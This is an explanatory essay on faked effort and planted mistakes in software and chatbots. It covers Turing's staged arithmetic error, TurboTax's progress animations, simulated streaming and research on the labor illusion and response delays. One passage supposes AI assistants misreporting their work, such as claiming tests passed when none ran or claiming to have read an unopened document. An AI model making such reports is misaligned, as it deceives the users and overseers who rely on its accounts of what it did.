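# Faked effort and staged mistakes in AI systems: how they affect trust, and when they become manipulation

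## What counts as faked effort or a staged mistake?

Computer systems can look busier, slower or less certain than they are. A program can wait before showing a result it already has, run a progress bar from a timer instead of tracking the actual work, or make a spelling mistake that its programmer included on purpose. Turing (1950) described both the pause and the planted error before any working chatbot existed, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test.

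In that test, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Turing's sample dialogue, the machine is asked to add 34957 and 70764. It pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, and a person could make the same error by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column. Turing did not comment on the error. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* argues that such an able mathematician probably left it there on purpose, and a later passage in the paper makes that likely. Some critics held that an interrogator could identify the machine by its accurate arithmetic. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In a BBC broadcast of January 1952, quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), he allowed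 the machine other tricks, including "waiting a bit before giving the answer, or making spelling mistakes".

Unlike Turing's interrogator, people who use a tax program or a chatbot have not agreed to play a game in which the other side may deceive them.

Here, staged effort means a display of work, thought or waiting that does not match work the system did. Staged fallibility means hesitation, uncertainty or error that someone puts on deliberately to make a system seem human, modest or honest. Only staged fallibility requires intent. If a model reports a check it never ran, that is staged effort even if no designer planned the report. Honest mistakes are not staged fallibility. Real machines make plenty of them, as Turing told BBC listeners, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

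Both definitions compare what a system shows with the process behind it, so staging is hard to spot from the outside. The wrong answer 105621 looks the same whether a circuit failed, the program used a bad method, or the programmer wanted an error.

### The tax-return animations

TurboTax, an American tax-preparation program, provides a clear example of faked effort. In *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars* (The Atlantic, February 2017), Kaveh Waddell described an animation in which a virtual tax form lit up line by line while users were told that the program was looking over every detail of their return. Waddell and a colleague read the website's source code and found that the animation did not appear to communicate with the company's servers once it started, and that every user saw the same sequence for the same length of time. At least one other page, where three bars filled up during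 a supposed search for tax breaks, worked the same way.

Rob Castro, a spokesperson for TurboTax's parent company Intuit, said that doing taxes tends to involve stress and anxiety, and that the company used animation and other design elements to give customers "peace of mind that their returns are accurate". Waddell also saw a commercial motive, because customers accept the fee more easily when the software seems to work hard on their returns.

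TurboTax's animation misrepresented the timing of its checks. It presented a check as happening at that moment and lasting as long as the animation, but nothing in the source code tied the animation to such a check. The code does not establish that TurboTax failed to check anyone's return, and Waddell suspected that the program had been checking entries as users typed them.

Staging can also exaggerate real work. Eytan Adar, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Waddell about a bargaining game he had built nearly two decades earlier. The software encrypted, transmitted and compared two players' bids almost instantly, and the speed disappointed players. Adar added an animation that filled the screen with asterisks. Players then seemed more delighted, though he never tested this formally. Adar calls such designs "benevolent deception". Researchers later named a related effect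 the labor illusion, in which people value a service more when they watch it appear to work.

### How a chatbot delivers an answer

With a chatbot, the display is usually the answer itself. A large language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Writing therefore takes time that no designer added. Nearly all chatbots stream their answers, showing the text on screen piece by piece as the model produces it.

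Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, define time to first token as the interval between sending a prompt and seeing the first token of the reply. The whole delivery then takes roughly

total time = time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ tokens per second).

In the experiment, text appeared at 25 tokens per second once it had started. A 300-token answer would finish after about 14 seconds with a 2-second initial wait, and after about 32 seconds with a 20-second wait.

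The wait before an answer appears can have several real causes. The request crosses a network and may queue behind others, and the model has to process the prompt. A reasoning model also writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it begins the answer. Some operators hold text back to moderate or translate it, and OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends processing the text in chunks to shorten the wait.

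A wait can be real and still be unrelated to how much thought went into an answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. They found that answers of the same length from the same model took different times to arrive because congestion varied at the companies running the models. A user who assumed that the slower answer was more carefully considered would be wrong, even though nobody had staged the delay.

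Other waits are deliberate. Tan and colleagues' software held back the start of each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, depending on the participant's assigned group. Operators have even more freedom with a response cache, which stores earlier answers and returns one when the same question comes up again. The model writes nothing during a replay, so the operator can show the text at once or reveal it gradually at any speed. The French site showed its replays in a fraction of a second.

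Making a finished text look like a live one takes very little code. Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, offers *simulateStreamingMiddleware()*, which converts a complete response into a simulated stream. Its *simulateReadableStream* releases ready-made text after a delay that the developer sets, with further delays between the pieces. *smoothStream* works on live output, which it buffers and releases in even chunks, by default 10 milliseconds apart. Vercel offers these tools for ordinary purposes such as testing, a consistent interface and comfortable reading. Smoothing a live stream seems harmless, since the model is still writing and only the rhythm changes. Streaming a stored answer is harder to judge because it shows writing that is not taking place. How much that misleads users depends on whether they take streaming as a sign of work or just as the way text arrives.

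### Six kinds of staging

The simplest kind of faked effort is an added wait, where the system delays showing a result it already has. Waddell mentions a site for choosing phone plans that slowed its responses to convince users that the results were customised. A wait is truthful if it ends when the work ends. A deliberate pause can also be truthful if the system labels it as deliberate on screen.

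Displays of activity, such as spinners, progress bars and messages like "searching the web", go further and describe the work. A bare spinner indicates only that something is pending, which is usually true. A message that names a step conveys more, and it is truthful when the step itself triggers it. OpenAI's guide recommends showing users the steps a system is taking, and adds that "the more real progress you can show, the better". The word "real" matters because a developer can script the same messages to run on a timer.

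Typing cues suggest a person at a keyboard. Chatbot authors were already using them in the 1990s. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes Julia, a program of 1994 that imitated human typing with delays and uncorrected errors, and a 1995 contest entry that typed so slowly that one judge had time for only one or two questions. The slowness had a practical benefit for the contestant, since fewer questions gave the program fewer chances to fail. Later versions are more exact. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, delayed each message by a number of seconds equal to

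1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × *n* + N(0.03, 0.003) × *m* + Γ(2.5, 0.25).

Here *n* is the number of characters in the reply and *m* is the number in the message it answers. N(0.3, 0.03) is a random number drawn from a bell curve around 0.3, so the second term imitates typing at about 0.3 seconds per character. The third term imitates reading. The last term imitates thinking and is drawn from a lopsided distribution in which long values are rare. A 30-character reply to a 60-character message would be delayed by about 11.8 seconds, plus the "thinking" time.

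A single message can involve both real and staged delays. *Who are you?* (2026), a study in which a model impersonated particular people in a chat, made the system wait ten seconds, or until the reply was ready if that took longer, and then displayed the reply at 40 words per minute. Generating a reply took about 11 seconds on average, so much of the opening wait covered real computation, but the typing was entirely simulated. A truthful typing indicator would run only while the model is producing text and would not suggest that a human is writing.

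Voice systems can also fake effort with disfluencies, which is what speech researchers call "ums", pauses and self-corrections. According to *Turing's Error*, programmers wrote in by hand the humanlike "umms" that Google's voice assistant Duplex became known for. An "um" would be truthful if it played only while the system was still working out its next words. A spoken "I'm not sure" would have to meet a stricter condition, that the system is less reliable on that question than on others.

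Planted errors are the clearest kind of staged mistake. *Normality and the Turing Test* describes a program that used carefully calculated typing errors in the 1991 Loebner Prize, an early Turing-test competition. Designers can also change how people explain a system's real errors. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that made news in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language, so judges attributed its real failures to youth and limited English. Designers can stage ignorance too. Jones and Bergen prompted a model to leave out apostrophes and play a teenager without expansive knowledge of the world. A mistake is truthful when the system made it while trying to be right, or when the user knows it was planted, as in a proofreading exercise.

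Reports of work not done are statements rather than cues. A coding assistant might write that all the tests pass when it ran none, or a research assistant might claim to have read a document that it never opened. Such a report is true only if the system performed the action, so it is easier to check than most cues, at least where the action would leave a record such as a log. A model's displayed reasoning is harder to check, because the model did write the text and the doubt is whether that text reflects what determined the answer.

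### Liking, perceived quality, trust and reliance

People who defend or attack staging often say that it "builds trust", but they can mean different things by it. Liking is how pleasant someone finds a system. Perceived quality is how good they judge an answer to be, whatever its real quality. Stated trust is what they say when a researcher asks whether they trust the system. Reliance is acting on the output, such as filing an AI-prepared tax return without reviewing it. Researchers measure the first three mostly with ratings and choices. To measure reliance, they have to observe what people do, ideally including when the system is wrong.

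The four can change independently. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's hesitant manner and still check every figure it gives, or dislike a program, rate it poorly and follow it anyway because of a deadline. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the wait changed how thoughtful and useful people found the answers, but their logged behaviour, such as sending prompts and copying text, stayed much the same. Even that behaviour is an imperfect measure of reliance, since a person can copy a paragraph in order to rewrite it. Castro's "peace of mind" is a less direct measure because it describes a feeling, and it would take other evidence to show whether calmer customers checked their returns less.

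Nor is more trust always better. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system really is. A taxpayer with calibrated trust would accept the program's figure where it is nearly always right and go over the entries where it often fails. To help with that, a cue has to turn up more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In terms of probability,

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue, if the answer is right) ÷ P(cue, if the answer is wrong).

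Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. It displays a message that it has matched a figure against the user's bank records with 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Because the message is three times as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one, it raises the odds to 12 to 1, and the user can reasonably be about 92% confident. If the designer instead shows the message every time, it is equally likely to appear with right and wrong answers, so the chance that an answer is right stays at 80%, but a user who takes the message at face value will still feel about 92% sure.

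A fixed display like this could still bring an overly suspicious user's average level of trust closer to the right one. But it would raise trust just as much in the returns that contain mistakes, which the user most needs to check.

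## Why do people take visible effort as a sign of quality?

People tend to rate a thing more highly when they think more work went into it. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. Readers who struggle to say how good a poem is can easily see that 18 hours of work is more than 4. The rule usually works because, as the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out, paintings and papers that took longer to make and revise tend to be better, other things being equal. It fails when inspiration comes quickly, and when people are wrong about how much work the maker did.

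In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) tested whether people use effort to judge quality by keeping an object the same and changing only the time it had supposedly taken. Participants in one experiment read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours gave it higher ratings for liking and quality, and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it. Another experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants were told that *12 Lines* took 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Self-described art experts relied on the stated hours about as much as novices did.

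In the last experiment, participants rated a piece of medieval armour from either a sharp or a blurry picture, and were told that it had taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours to make. The stated hours affected their ratings more when the picture was blurry. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position to the people who saw the blurry picture, because they cannot judge much of the answer's quality for themselves.

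Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the poem and painting experiments with people recruited online. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised second attempt at the poem experiment gave mixed results. The two experiments may differ because the painting participants could compare two working times, while each poem reader saw only one and had no way to tell whether it was long.

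Whether people take effort as a sign of quality also depends on what they believe good work requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, presented some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they changed only whether participants judged quality or talent first. Participants inferred high quality from long hours only when they had in mind the idea that good art takes effort. Long hours can even count against a maker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, reported an "effort-derogation effect" for drawings from a test of everyday creativity. With software, a fast answer might suggest either a careless system or a very capable one.

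### Effort as a favour

People who use the effort heuristic treat work as evidence of a product's quality. Customers may also reward work because they feel they owe something in return, which psychologists call reciprocity. Morales (2005), in *Giving Firms an "E" for Effort*, tested this in three laboratory experiments. When a firm put extra effort into making or displaying its products, people were willing to pay more, chose the store more often and gave better overall evaluations, even if the products were no better.

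Morales found that participants rewarded firms for their effort because they felt grateful. When participants inferred that a firm was making the effort to persuade them, they no longer felt grateful and no longer rewarded it. This is a problem for people who stage effort, because they usually do it to persuade.

### The labor illusion

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked whether a website could also get credit for visible effort. Customers on a website cannot see an employee working for them, and a fast site can look as if it did nothing. The study ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating sites. Most relevant to staged effort, a display of searching raised ratings, although the amount of searching made no detectable difference. Longer waits did not raise ratings further once the display was there.

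Buell and Norton's main measure, perceived value, averaged four answers on a 7-point scale: whether the service was high quality, whether participants would want to use it, what they would pay, and whether other people would approve of it. Results were similar when they used the quality question alone. They did not measure reliance, meaning whether people acted on the results without checking them.

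In the first experiment, 266 people searched online for the same trip. Some got results at once, and the rest waited 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds. During the wait, one group saw only a progress bar. Another group also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching, with fares appearing as it "found" them. The software stretched or compressed this animation to fit the wait, so people saw the same number of sites and fares however long they waited. Everyone then got the same flights. Perceived value averaged 5.36 with the list and 4.96 with the bar alone, and the advantage was similar at every length of wait. Ratings generally fell as waits grew longer. Buell and Norton interpreted the results as showing that the list's benefit began to decline after 30 seconds.

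Buell and Norton also tested whether people would still like a slow site if they had tried a fast one. In a laboratory, 118 people used two competing travel sites with different branding and identical results. One site answered instantly and the other took 30 or 60 seconds. When the slower site showed the running display, 62% preferred it at 30 seconds and 63% at 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. Doubling the wait therefore did not make the slower site more appealing in either case. This is the most striking of the five experiments, because with the running display a majority chose the site that made them wait for the same results. However, participants were only stating a preference between simulated sites, and nobody had to book a trip.

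The third experiment, with 143 people, tested other explanations, such as that the display just informs people that a travel site searches many places. To check this, Buell and Norton showed some participants a list of roughly 100 sites beforehand, with a message that the service was preparing to search them. The averages below are on 7-point scales, except those in the last column, which are participants' own guesses.

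| What participants saw | Perceived value | Perceived effort | Gratitude and goodwill | Sites they thought it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant results | 4.76 | 5.07 | 4.90 | 19 |
| List of sites, then instant results | 4.97 | 5.13 | 5.09 | 25 |
| 30 seconds with a progress bar | 3.82 | 4.59 | 3.44 | 21 |
| List of sites, then 30 seconds with a bar | 4.49 | 4.75 | 4.43 | 53 |
| 30 seconds with the running display | 5.13 | 5.50 | 5.19 | 28 |

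People who read the list and then waited valued the service less than people who watched the display, even though they thought it had searched 53 sites, almost twice as many as the display group thought. So believing the service had searched more sites does not explain the effect. Relief from uncertainty does not explain it either, because every group that waited had a progress bar and reported similar unease.

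The table also shows that participants perceived less effort after a 30-second wait with a progress bar than after instant results. The display's advantage was 1.31 points over that wait, but only 0.37 over instant results. Much of the benefit in this experiment came from undoing the harm of the delay, and an operator with a fast system could avoid that harm by not adding a delay.

Buell and Norton next varied the amount of searching. All 116 participants waited 30 seconds. The site reported either 15 results from 3 sites or 433 results from 36 sites, with the same best flight on top. Perceived value was 4.89 with the running display and 4.46 without it, and satisfaction and expected future use were also higher with the display. The number of sites had no significant effect on any of these measures, although participants noticed the difference and guessed a higher number when more sites were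 reported.

The display added 0.69 points when the site reported searching 36 sites and 0.21 when it reported 3, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. A formal test did not find that the two gains differed, but with 54 people in the 3-site groups and 62 in the others, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The "actual" searching was also simulated. The experiment supports the conclusion that people were fairly insensitive to how much work a site reported, and that watching the work mattered more.

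Buell and Norton distinguish operational transparency from the labor illusion. Operational transparency means showing customers the real operations. For example, a Spanish bank redesigned its cash machines to show a picture of the notes as the machine counted them. The labor illusion is the customer's impression of effort, which can arise with or without real operations. In the travel experiments, real operations and the appearance of effort looked identical on screen.

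### When the result is poor

For the last experiment, Buell and Norton built a dating site called "Perfect Match" and tested it on 280 people in a laboratory. Participants entered their preferences, and the site displayed a message that it had found 127 possible matches nearby. One version showed a counter ticking through the 127 people while the participant's chosen characteristics appeared on screen. Everyone received the same fictional profile, with a compatibility score of 96.4%, except for the photograph, which a separate group had already rated as attractive, average or unattractive.

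With an attractive photograph, the display again raised scores. A 15-second wait with the display scored 4.06, against 3.34 for instant results and 3.05 for a 15-second wait with a bar. The gain over instant results was only marginally significant, and at 30 seconds the display's score had dropped to 3.42. With an unattractive photograph, the display lowered scores. Instant results scored 3.24 and a 15-second wait with a bar scored 3.23, but 15 seconds of visible searching scored 2.47, and 30 seconds scored 2.10. For average photographs, the differences were not significant.

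A user who gets a bad match instantly can still think the site barely searched, but after watching it search through 127 people, the user may conclude that it could do no better. If AI users respond the same way, staged effort would help a system most when its answers already look good and hurt it when they look bad. The experiment did not test answers that look good but are wrong, because participants could see at once whether they liked the photograph.

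Buell and Norton explain the labor illusion mainly through reciprocity: the display makes the site seem to work harder, people feel grateful, and gratitude makes them value the service more. They tested this chain with a path analysis, which estimates how strongly each step is associated with the next. In the third experiment, the standardised coefficients were 0.23 from display to perceived effort, 0.58 from effort to gratitude, and 0.68 from gratitude to value. These results fit the chain, but they might also fit other explanations. Participants rated the value of the service before they answered the questions about effort and gratitude, so people who already liked the site may have given it high marks on everything. The effort scale also included ratings of the site's expertise and thoroughness, which are close to ratings of quality.

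Gratitude alone doesn't easily explain the dating results either. We would expect grateful customers to forgive a bad match from a site that tried hard, but these participants marked the site down. People probably both credit the effort as a favour and use it as evidence of what the service can do.

### Do people credit machines with effort?

People seem to feel indebted to software that appears to work hard, even though software does not get tired. In *The dual role of perceived effort in personalized recommendations*, Tsekouras and Li (2015) ran two experiments on recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to suit a shopper's preferences. Shoppers rated an agent's quality higher when they thought it had worked harder. They rated it lower when they had to work harder themselves, but less so if the agent also seemed to be working hard. A later version of the research by Tsekouras,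 Li and Benbasat (2021) describes this as a kind of social exchange, in which users weigh their own effort against the agent's. A site that asks twenty questions and then answers instantly may therefore have more to gain from a search animation than one that asks a single question.

In both versions, the pattern was weaker when people were familiar with the kind of product. This agrees with the blurry armour result and suggests that staged effort would work best on the users least able to judge the answer.

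People's beliefs about effort also affect what they think of AI-made products. Rix, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithm Discount*, studied digital news through 41 interviews and a survey of 421 people. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents chose between offers with different features, to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. On average, respondents valued news from human writers more than news from algorithms. The size of this discount depended on how much love and effort people believed had gone into the product, how curious they were about AI-made products, and the type of article. Knowing more about AI made no difference, according to Eisenbeis's (2025) summary of the study, *Der „Algorithm-Discount“*. Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025), in *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, also found that people attribute less effort and creativity to AI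 output, and that this partly explains why they think less of it.

These findings give operators a commercial reason to make AI look busy, but they do not show that this would change what people do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to assess the opening of a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story, but not the time they spent reading or the money and work they would give to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. If an AI label can lower people's opinions without changing their behavior, a display of effort that raises their opinions might not change their behavior either.

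The travel and dating results probably carry over best to tasks where more work plausibly means a better result, such as searching documents or checking a tax return. Buell and Norton expect effort to matter most where the output is important and people see a strong link between effort and quality, which is typical of services tailored to one person. Their waiting times are much less likely to carry over. The decline began after about 30 seconds for flights and 15 for dates, and they suggest that people had learned to expect slower searches from travel sites. Chatbot users have different habits, so experiments on chatbot delays are needed to find out how long a wait they accept.

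### When every answer comes with a long wait

Reading effort as a sign of quality can be perfectly rational, and this is exactly what makes it exploitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user believes 70% of a system's answers are careful. The user has also noticed that a long wait comes before 80% of the careful answers and 30% of the careless ones. After a long wait, the chance that an answer is careful is

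(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 86%.

Out of 100 answers, 65 arrive slowly, and 56 of those are careful. The other 35 arrive quickly, and only 14 of them (40%) are careful. Speed is a useful warning because a user with time to check 35 answers could check the quick ones and catch 21 of the 30 careless answers.

Now the operator adds a long wait before every answer. The answers stay the same, so 70 out of 100 are still careful, but a user who has not heard about the change will be 86% confident that each one is careful. All 30 careless answers now come after a long wait, up from 9, so the user no longer has a reason to suspect the 21 that used to come quickly.

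Once users learn of the practice, they can infer nothing from the wait, and their confidence should return to 70%. They are no longer overconfident, but they can't tell which answers are more likely to be careless. Checking 35 at random would catch only about 10 or 11 careless ones, and every answer still takes longer than it would without the practice.

Added waits also make an honest system's long waits weaker evidence of care if users cannot tell which systems add them. Suppose half the operators add a wait to every answer and half add none, and that all of them are equally careful and handle the same number of questions. A long wait then comes before 90% of careful answers (the average of 80% and 100%) and 65% of careless ones (the average of 30% and 100%). A well-informed user who sees a long wait should therefore be about 76% confident that the answer is careful, even when it comes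 from an honest system, for which 86% would be right. A quick answer can only come from an honest system, so it still warrants only 40% confidence.

On average, users will rate the honest systems about 64% careful and the staged ones 76%, although the true figure for both is 70%. Users mark an honest operator down for its quick answers and give it only part of the credit for its slow ones. The operator could remove that disadvantage by adding delays too. If every operator does this, users will again rate them all at 70%, and none will have gained from the delays.

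Real users will not calculate like this, and they may be slow to learn that a wait is fake. If they rarely find out which answers were careless, they have little chance to notice that slow answers are no better. When they do find out that a wait is fake, they may also react more strongly than the calculation would justify. Buell and Norton warn firms that customers who suspect manipulation may stop treating effort as a sign of quality, and Morales's participants stopped feeling grateful for effort when they saw it as persuasion. Users could also become suspicious of systems whose progress messages are true.

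## Does a slower reply make an AI answer seem better?

Slower replies sometimes make AI answers seem better. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, people who waited longer rated the chatbot's answers slightly more thoughtful and useful, but did not say they trusted them more. Earlier experiments, with forecasting programs and customer-service chatbots, mostly found that people rated slower machines lower. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave the machines different tasks and asked people different questions about them.

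### Slow forecasts from people and from algorithms

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven experiments with 1,928 people. In the first two, participants imagined being university admissions officers or sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm, "StatCast", before making a prediction. They read how quickly each prediction had arrived (for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause") and then rated its accuracy. They rated the colleague's predictions as more accurate when they came slowly, but StatCast's as more accurate when they came fast.

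The third experiment, with 486 people, examined why. Participants took a slow response as a sign of more effort from both the colleague and the algorithm. But 81% considered sales forecasting difficult for a human, and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. When participants thought the colleague had worked harder, they also thought the prediction was more accurate, but for the algorithm, perceived effort and perceived accuracy were unrelated.

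| Average accuracy rating (out of 7) | Fast prediction | Slow prediction |
|---|---|---|
| From a colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| From an algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness lowered the algorithm's ratings by only 0.22 points, while it raised the colleague's by 1.51. The idea that people ignore a machine's effort doesn't explain the algorithm's drop, because slowness would then make no difference to its ratings. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may think a slow algorithm is faulty, but they did not test this.

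If people expect machines to find forecasting easy, they should rate a slow machine more favorably on a task they think is hard. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 100 people each. They described a prediction as easy, with nine or ten pieces of information available, or as very difficult, with only one or two. For difficult predictions, participants judged slow answers more accurate than fast ones. The analysis combined ratings of human colleagues and algorithms and did not find that the pattern differed between them, but with only about 50 people judging each, it could easily have missed a difference. A supplementary experiment also departed from the main result. When the forecaster had average expertise, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones, even from an algorithm.

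The later experiments used a real algorithm's predictions for English second-tier football matches. One group saw 12 fast predictions and another saw 12 slow ones. Slow predictions scored lower from the start (4.33 against 4.77), and the gap had grown by the twelfth (3.96 against 4.74). The growing gap matters for AI products because people use the same system repeatedly.

In the final experiment, 200 people each picked three predictions and earned £0.05 for every one that came true. The experiment randomly made each prediction look fast (about 1 to 3 seconds) or slow (about 11 to 13 seconds). Participants chose fast predictions for 381 of their 600 picks (63.5%). This is evidence about reliance because people acted on the predictions for money, though the amounts were small. The preference was stronger among Americans (67.6%) than among British participants (59.3%), who knew the league better.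 As in the experiment with the blurry picture of armour, people relied more on a surface cue when they had less other information.

These participants all read a description of the delay or a number of seconds instead of waiting. The experiments therefore show what people infer from a response time, but not the effects of actually waiting, such as boredom and impatience.

### Customer-service chatbots

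Chatbot designers have sometimes slowed their systems down to make them seem more natural. The airline Lufthansa did this with its chatbot Mildred after customers complained about instant replies, according to *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022). To find out when such a delay works, the researchers had 202 students use a chatbot to look for a better mobile phone plan. It replied either almost instantly, in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, or after 2.3 seconds on average. The students knew they were talking to a chatbot.

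Gnewuch and colleagues measured social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something. Delayed replies raised it from 3.12 to 3.80 out of 7 among students who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it from 4.25 to 3.74 among those who had. These effects offset each other, so the overall average hardly changed, at 3.71 for instant replies and 3.76 for delayed ones.

Gnewuch and colleagues argue that newcomers judge a chatbot by their chats with people, who need time to read and type, while experienced users expect a machine to answer at once. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants what they expected, and people who have used chatbots may differ from newcomers in other ways. The delay made little difference to people's average intention to use the chatbot, which rose from 4.20 to 4.34 among newcomers and fell from 4.66 to 4.58 among experienced users.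 The researchers did not measure trust or how accurate participants thought the advice was.

Longer delays did more harm. The doctoral thesis *Social Actor or Technology?* (Seitz, 2024) describes four experiments by Seitz and Sigrid Bekmeier-Feuerhahn. In the first three, a travel-booking chatbot took 4 to 18 seconds to send each message, depending on the message's length, while the comparison chatbots took 1 second.

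In the third experiment, 315 people used working versions of these chatbots to find a hotel. Their intention to use the chatbot again averaged 3.43 out of 7 for the slow chatbot and 4.42 for a fast one with the same name and avatar. They also found the slow chatbot less useful, but were just as satisfied with the hotels it recommended.

Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn also showed that people judge the same delay differently when they think a human caused it. In the second experiment, two groups watched the same video of a slow agent helping a customer. Intention to use the service averaged 4.09 in the group that believed the agent was a chatbot and 4.58 in the group that believed it was a person. Compared with a fast chatbot, the slow chatbot fell short of people's expectations of its usefulness, but the shortfall for the supposed person was not statistically significant.

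The fourth experiment varied the task. Some of the 417 participants bought train tickets from a chatbot, and others asked one for an initial assessment of chest pain. The slow version waited 133 milliseconds per character, or about 13 seconds for a 100-character message. For train tickets, the delays lowered intention to use the chatbot from 4.60 to 3.13. For the medical assessment, the delays brought no benefit either, though the drop from 4.58 to 4.27 was not significant. The larger drop for train tickets fits the idea from the forecasting experiments that people penalise slowness when the job looks easy for a machine.

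### GPT-4o after 2, 9 or 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues tested delays with GPT-4o, which is much closer to the chatbots people use today. Their 240 participants were American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. About half did writing and brainstorming tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a school collaboration platform. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to quit a marketing job and become an artist. Everyone completed three tasks and could send as many prompts as they liked.

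Each participant experienced only one of the three delays before an answer began (2, 9 or 20 seconds) and saw only a pulsing cursor while waiting. Tan and colleagues left out messages such as "thinking" to test whether time alone could act as a signal. Commercial chatbots often show typing dots or progress messages, which may have their own effects.

After the last task, participants rated the answers as a whole on seven 7-point scales. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Both longer waits scored significantly higher than the 2-second wait but did not differ significantly from each other. Usefulness averaged 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9 seconds. The usefulness rating at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either.

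These differences are small, about 0.3 standard deviations between the 2-second and 9-second waits. With seven ratings tested, one or two might also differ by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the wait had no effect) below about 0.007. The p-value for thoughtfulness is right at that limit, at 0.007, but the one for usefulness is above it, at 0.028. The evidence that waiting makes answers seem thoughtful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them seem useful.

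The length of the wait had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which covered clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, meeting expectations and trustworthiness. For trustworthiness, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant". The average ratings for the different delays ranged from 5.80 to 6.19. The experiment had only about 80 people per delay, so it could have missed a small increase in trust.

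Tan and colleagues also asked participants whether they had noticed a delay. About 27% noticed it at 2 seconds, 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. The 140 people who noticed a delay described in their own words how it had affected them. The most common answer, given by 63 (45%), was that it had made little or no difference. Another 43 (31%) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About 14% suspected a technical problem, including one who wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

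Comments from the 43 people who thought the AI was thinking suggest why slower answers seemed more thoughtful. These people were only 18% of all participants, though Tan and colleagues did not ask those who had not noticed a delay. They also did not report whether these 43 people gave the higher ratings, which we would need to know to support this explanation properly.

Two features of the experiment leave some room for other explanations. GPT-4o wrote new answers for each participant, so people in different groups did not rate the same text. Random assignment should even out the quality on average, but some participants said the delays led them to put more information into each prompt, which could have produced better answers. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This rule allowed an extra 4 seconds in the 20-second group but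 only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each.

### Did people trust the slower answers more?

Some press coverage claimed that slower responses increased trust, but in the experiment, participants' ratings of trustworthiness did not rise. Elgan (2026), for example, wrote in a subheading of *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* that the researchers wanted slow responses "to make people trust the answer more". Tan and colleagues encouraged this reading by writing in their design advice that designers can use timing "to influence perceived quality, trust, and engagement", although their data support only the part about perceived quality.

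The New York University student newspaper WSN (2026) made two errors when it reported that participants found slower responses more "useful and intelligent" even though the output was identical. Participants did not rate intelligence, and the output was not identical. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, more carefully reported the results for thoughtfulness and usefulness. It also warned that people "may place undue trust in slower systems", which is a reasonable worry, but the experiment did not show this happening.

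In the study, making GPT-4o slower made its answers seem slightly more thoughtful. Felicia Tan, the paper's lead author, told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow", which is a broader claim than the results support.

### Should developers slow their chatbots down?

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of tools such as writing assistants might deliberately pace responses, even when the model could answer faster. They also suggest using pauses of around 9 seconds to prompt reflection, for example by asking users what they expect the answer to include. Very long waits need more care, because users may take them for faults. They recommend adapting the pace to the task, and either telling users about deliberate pacing or giving them some control over it.

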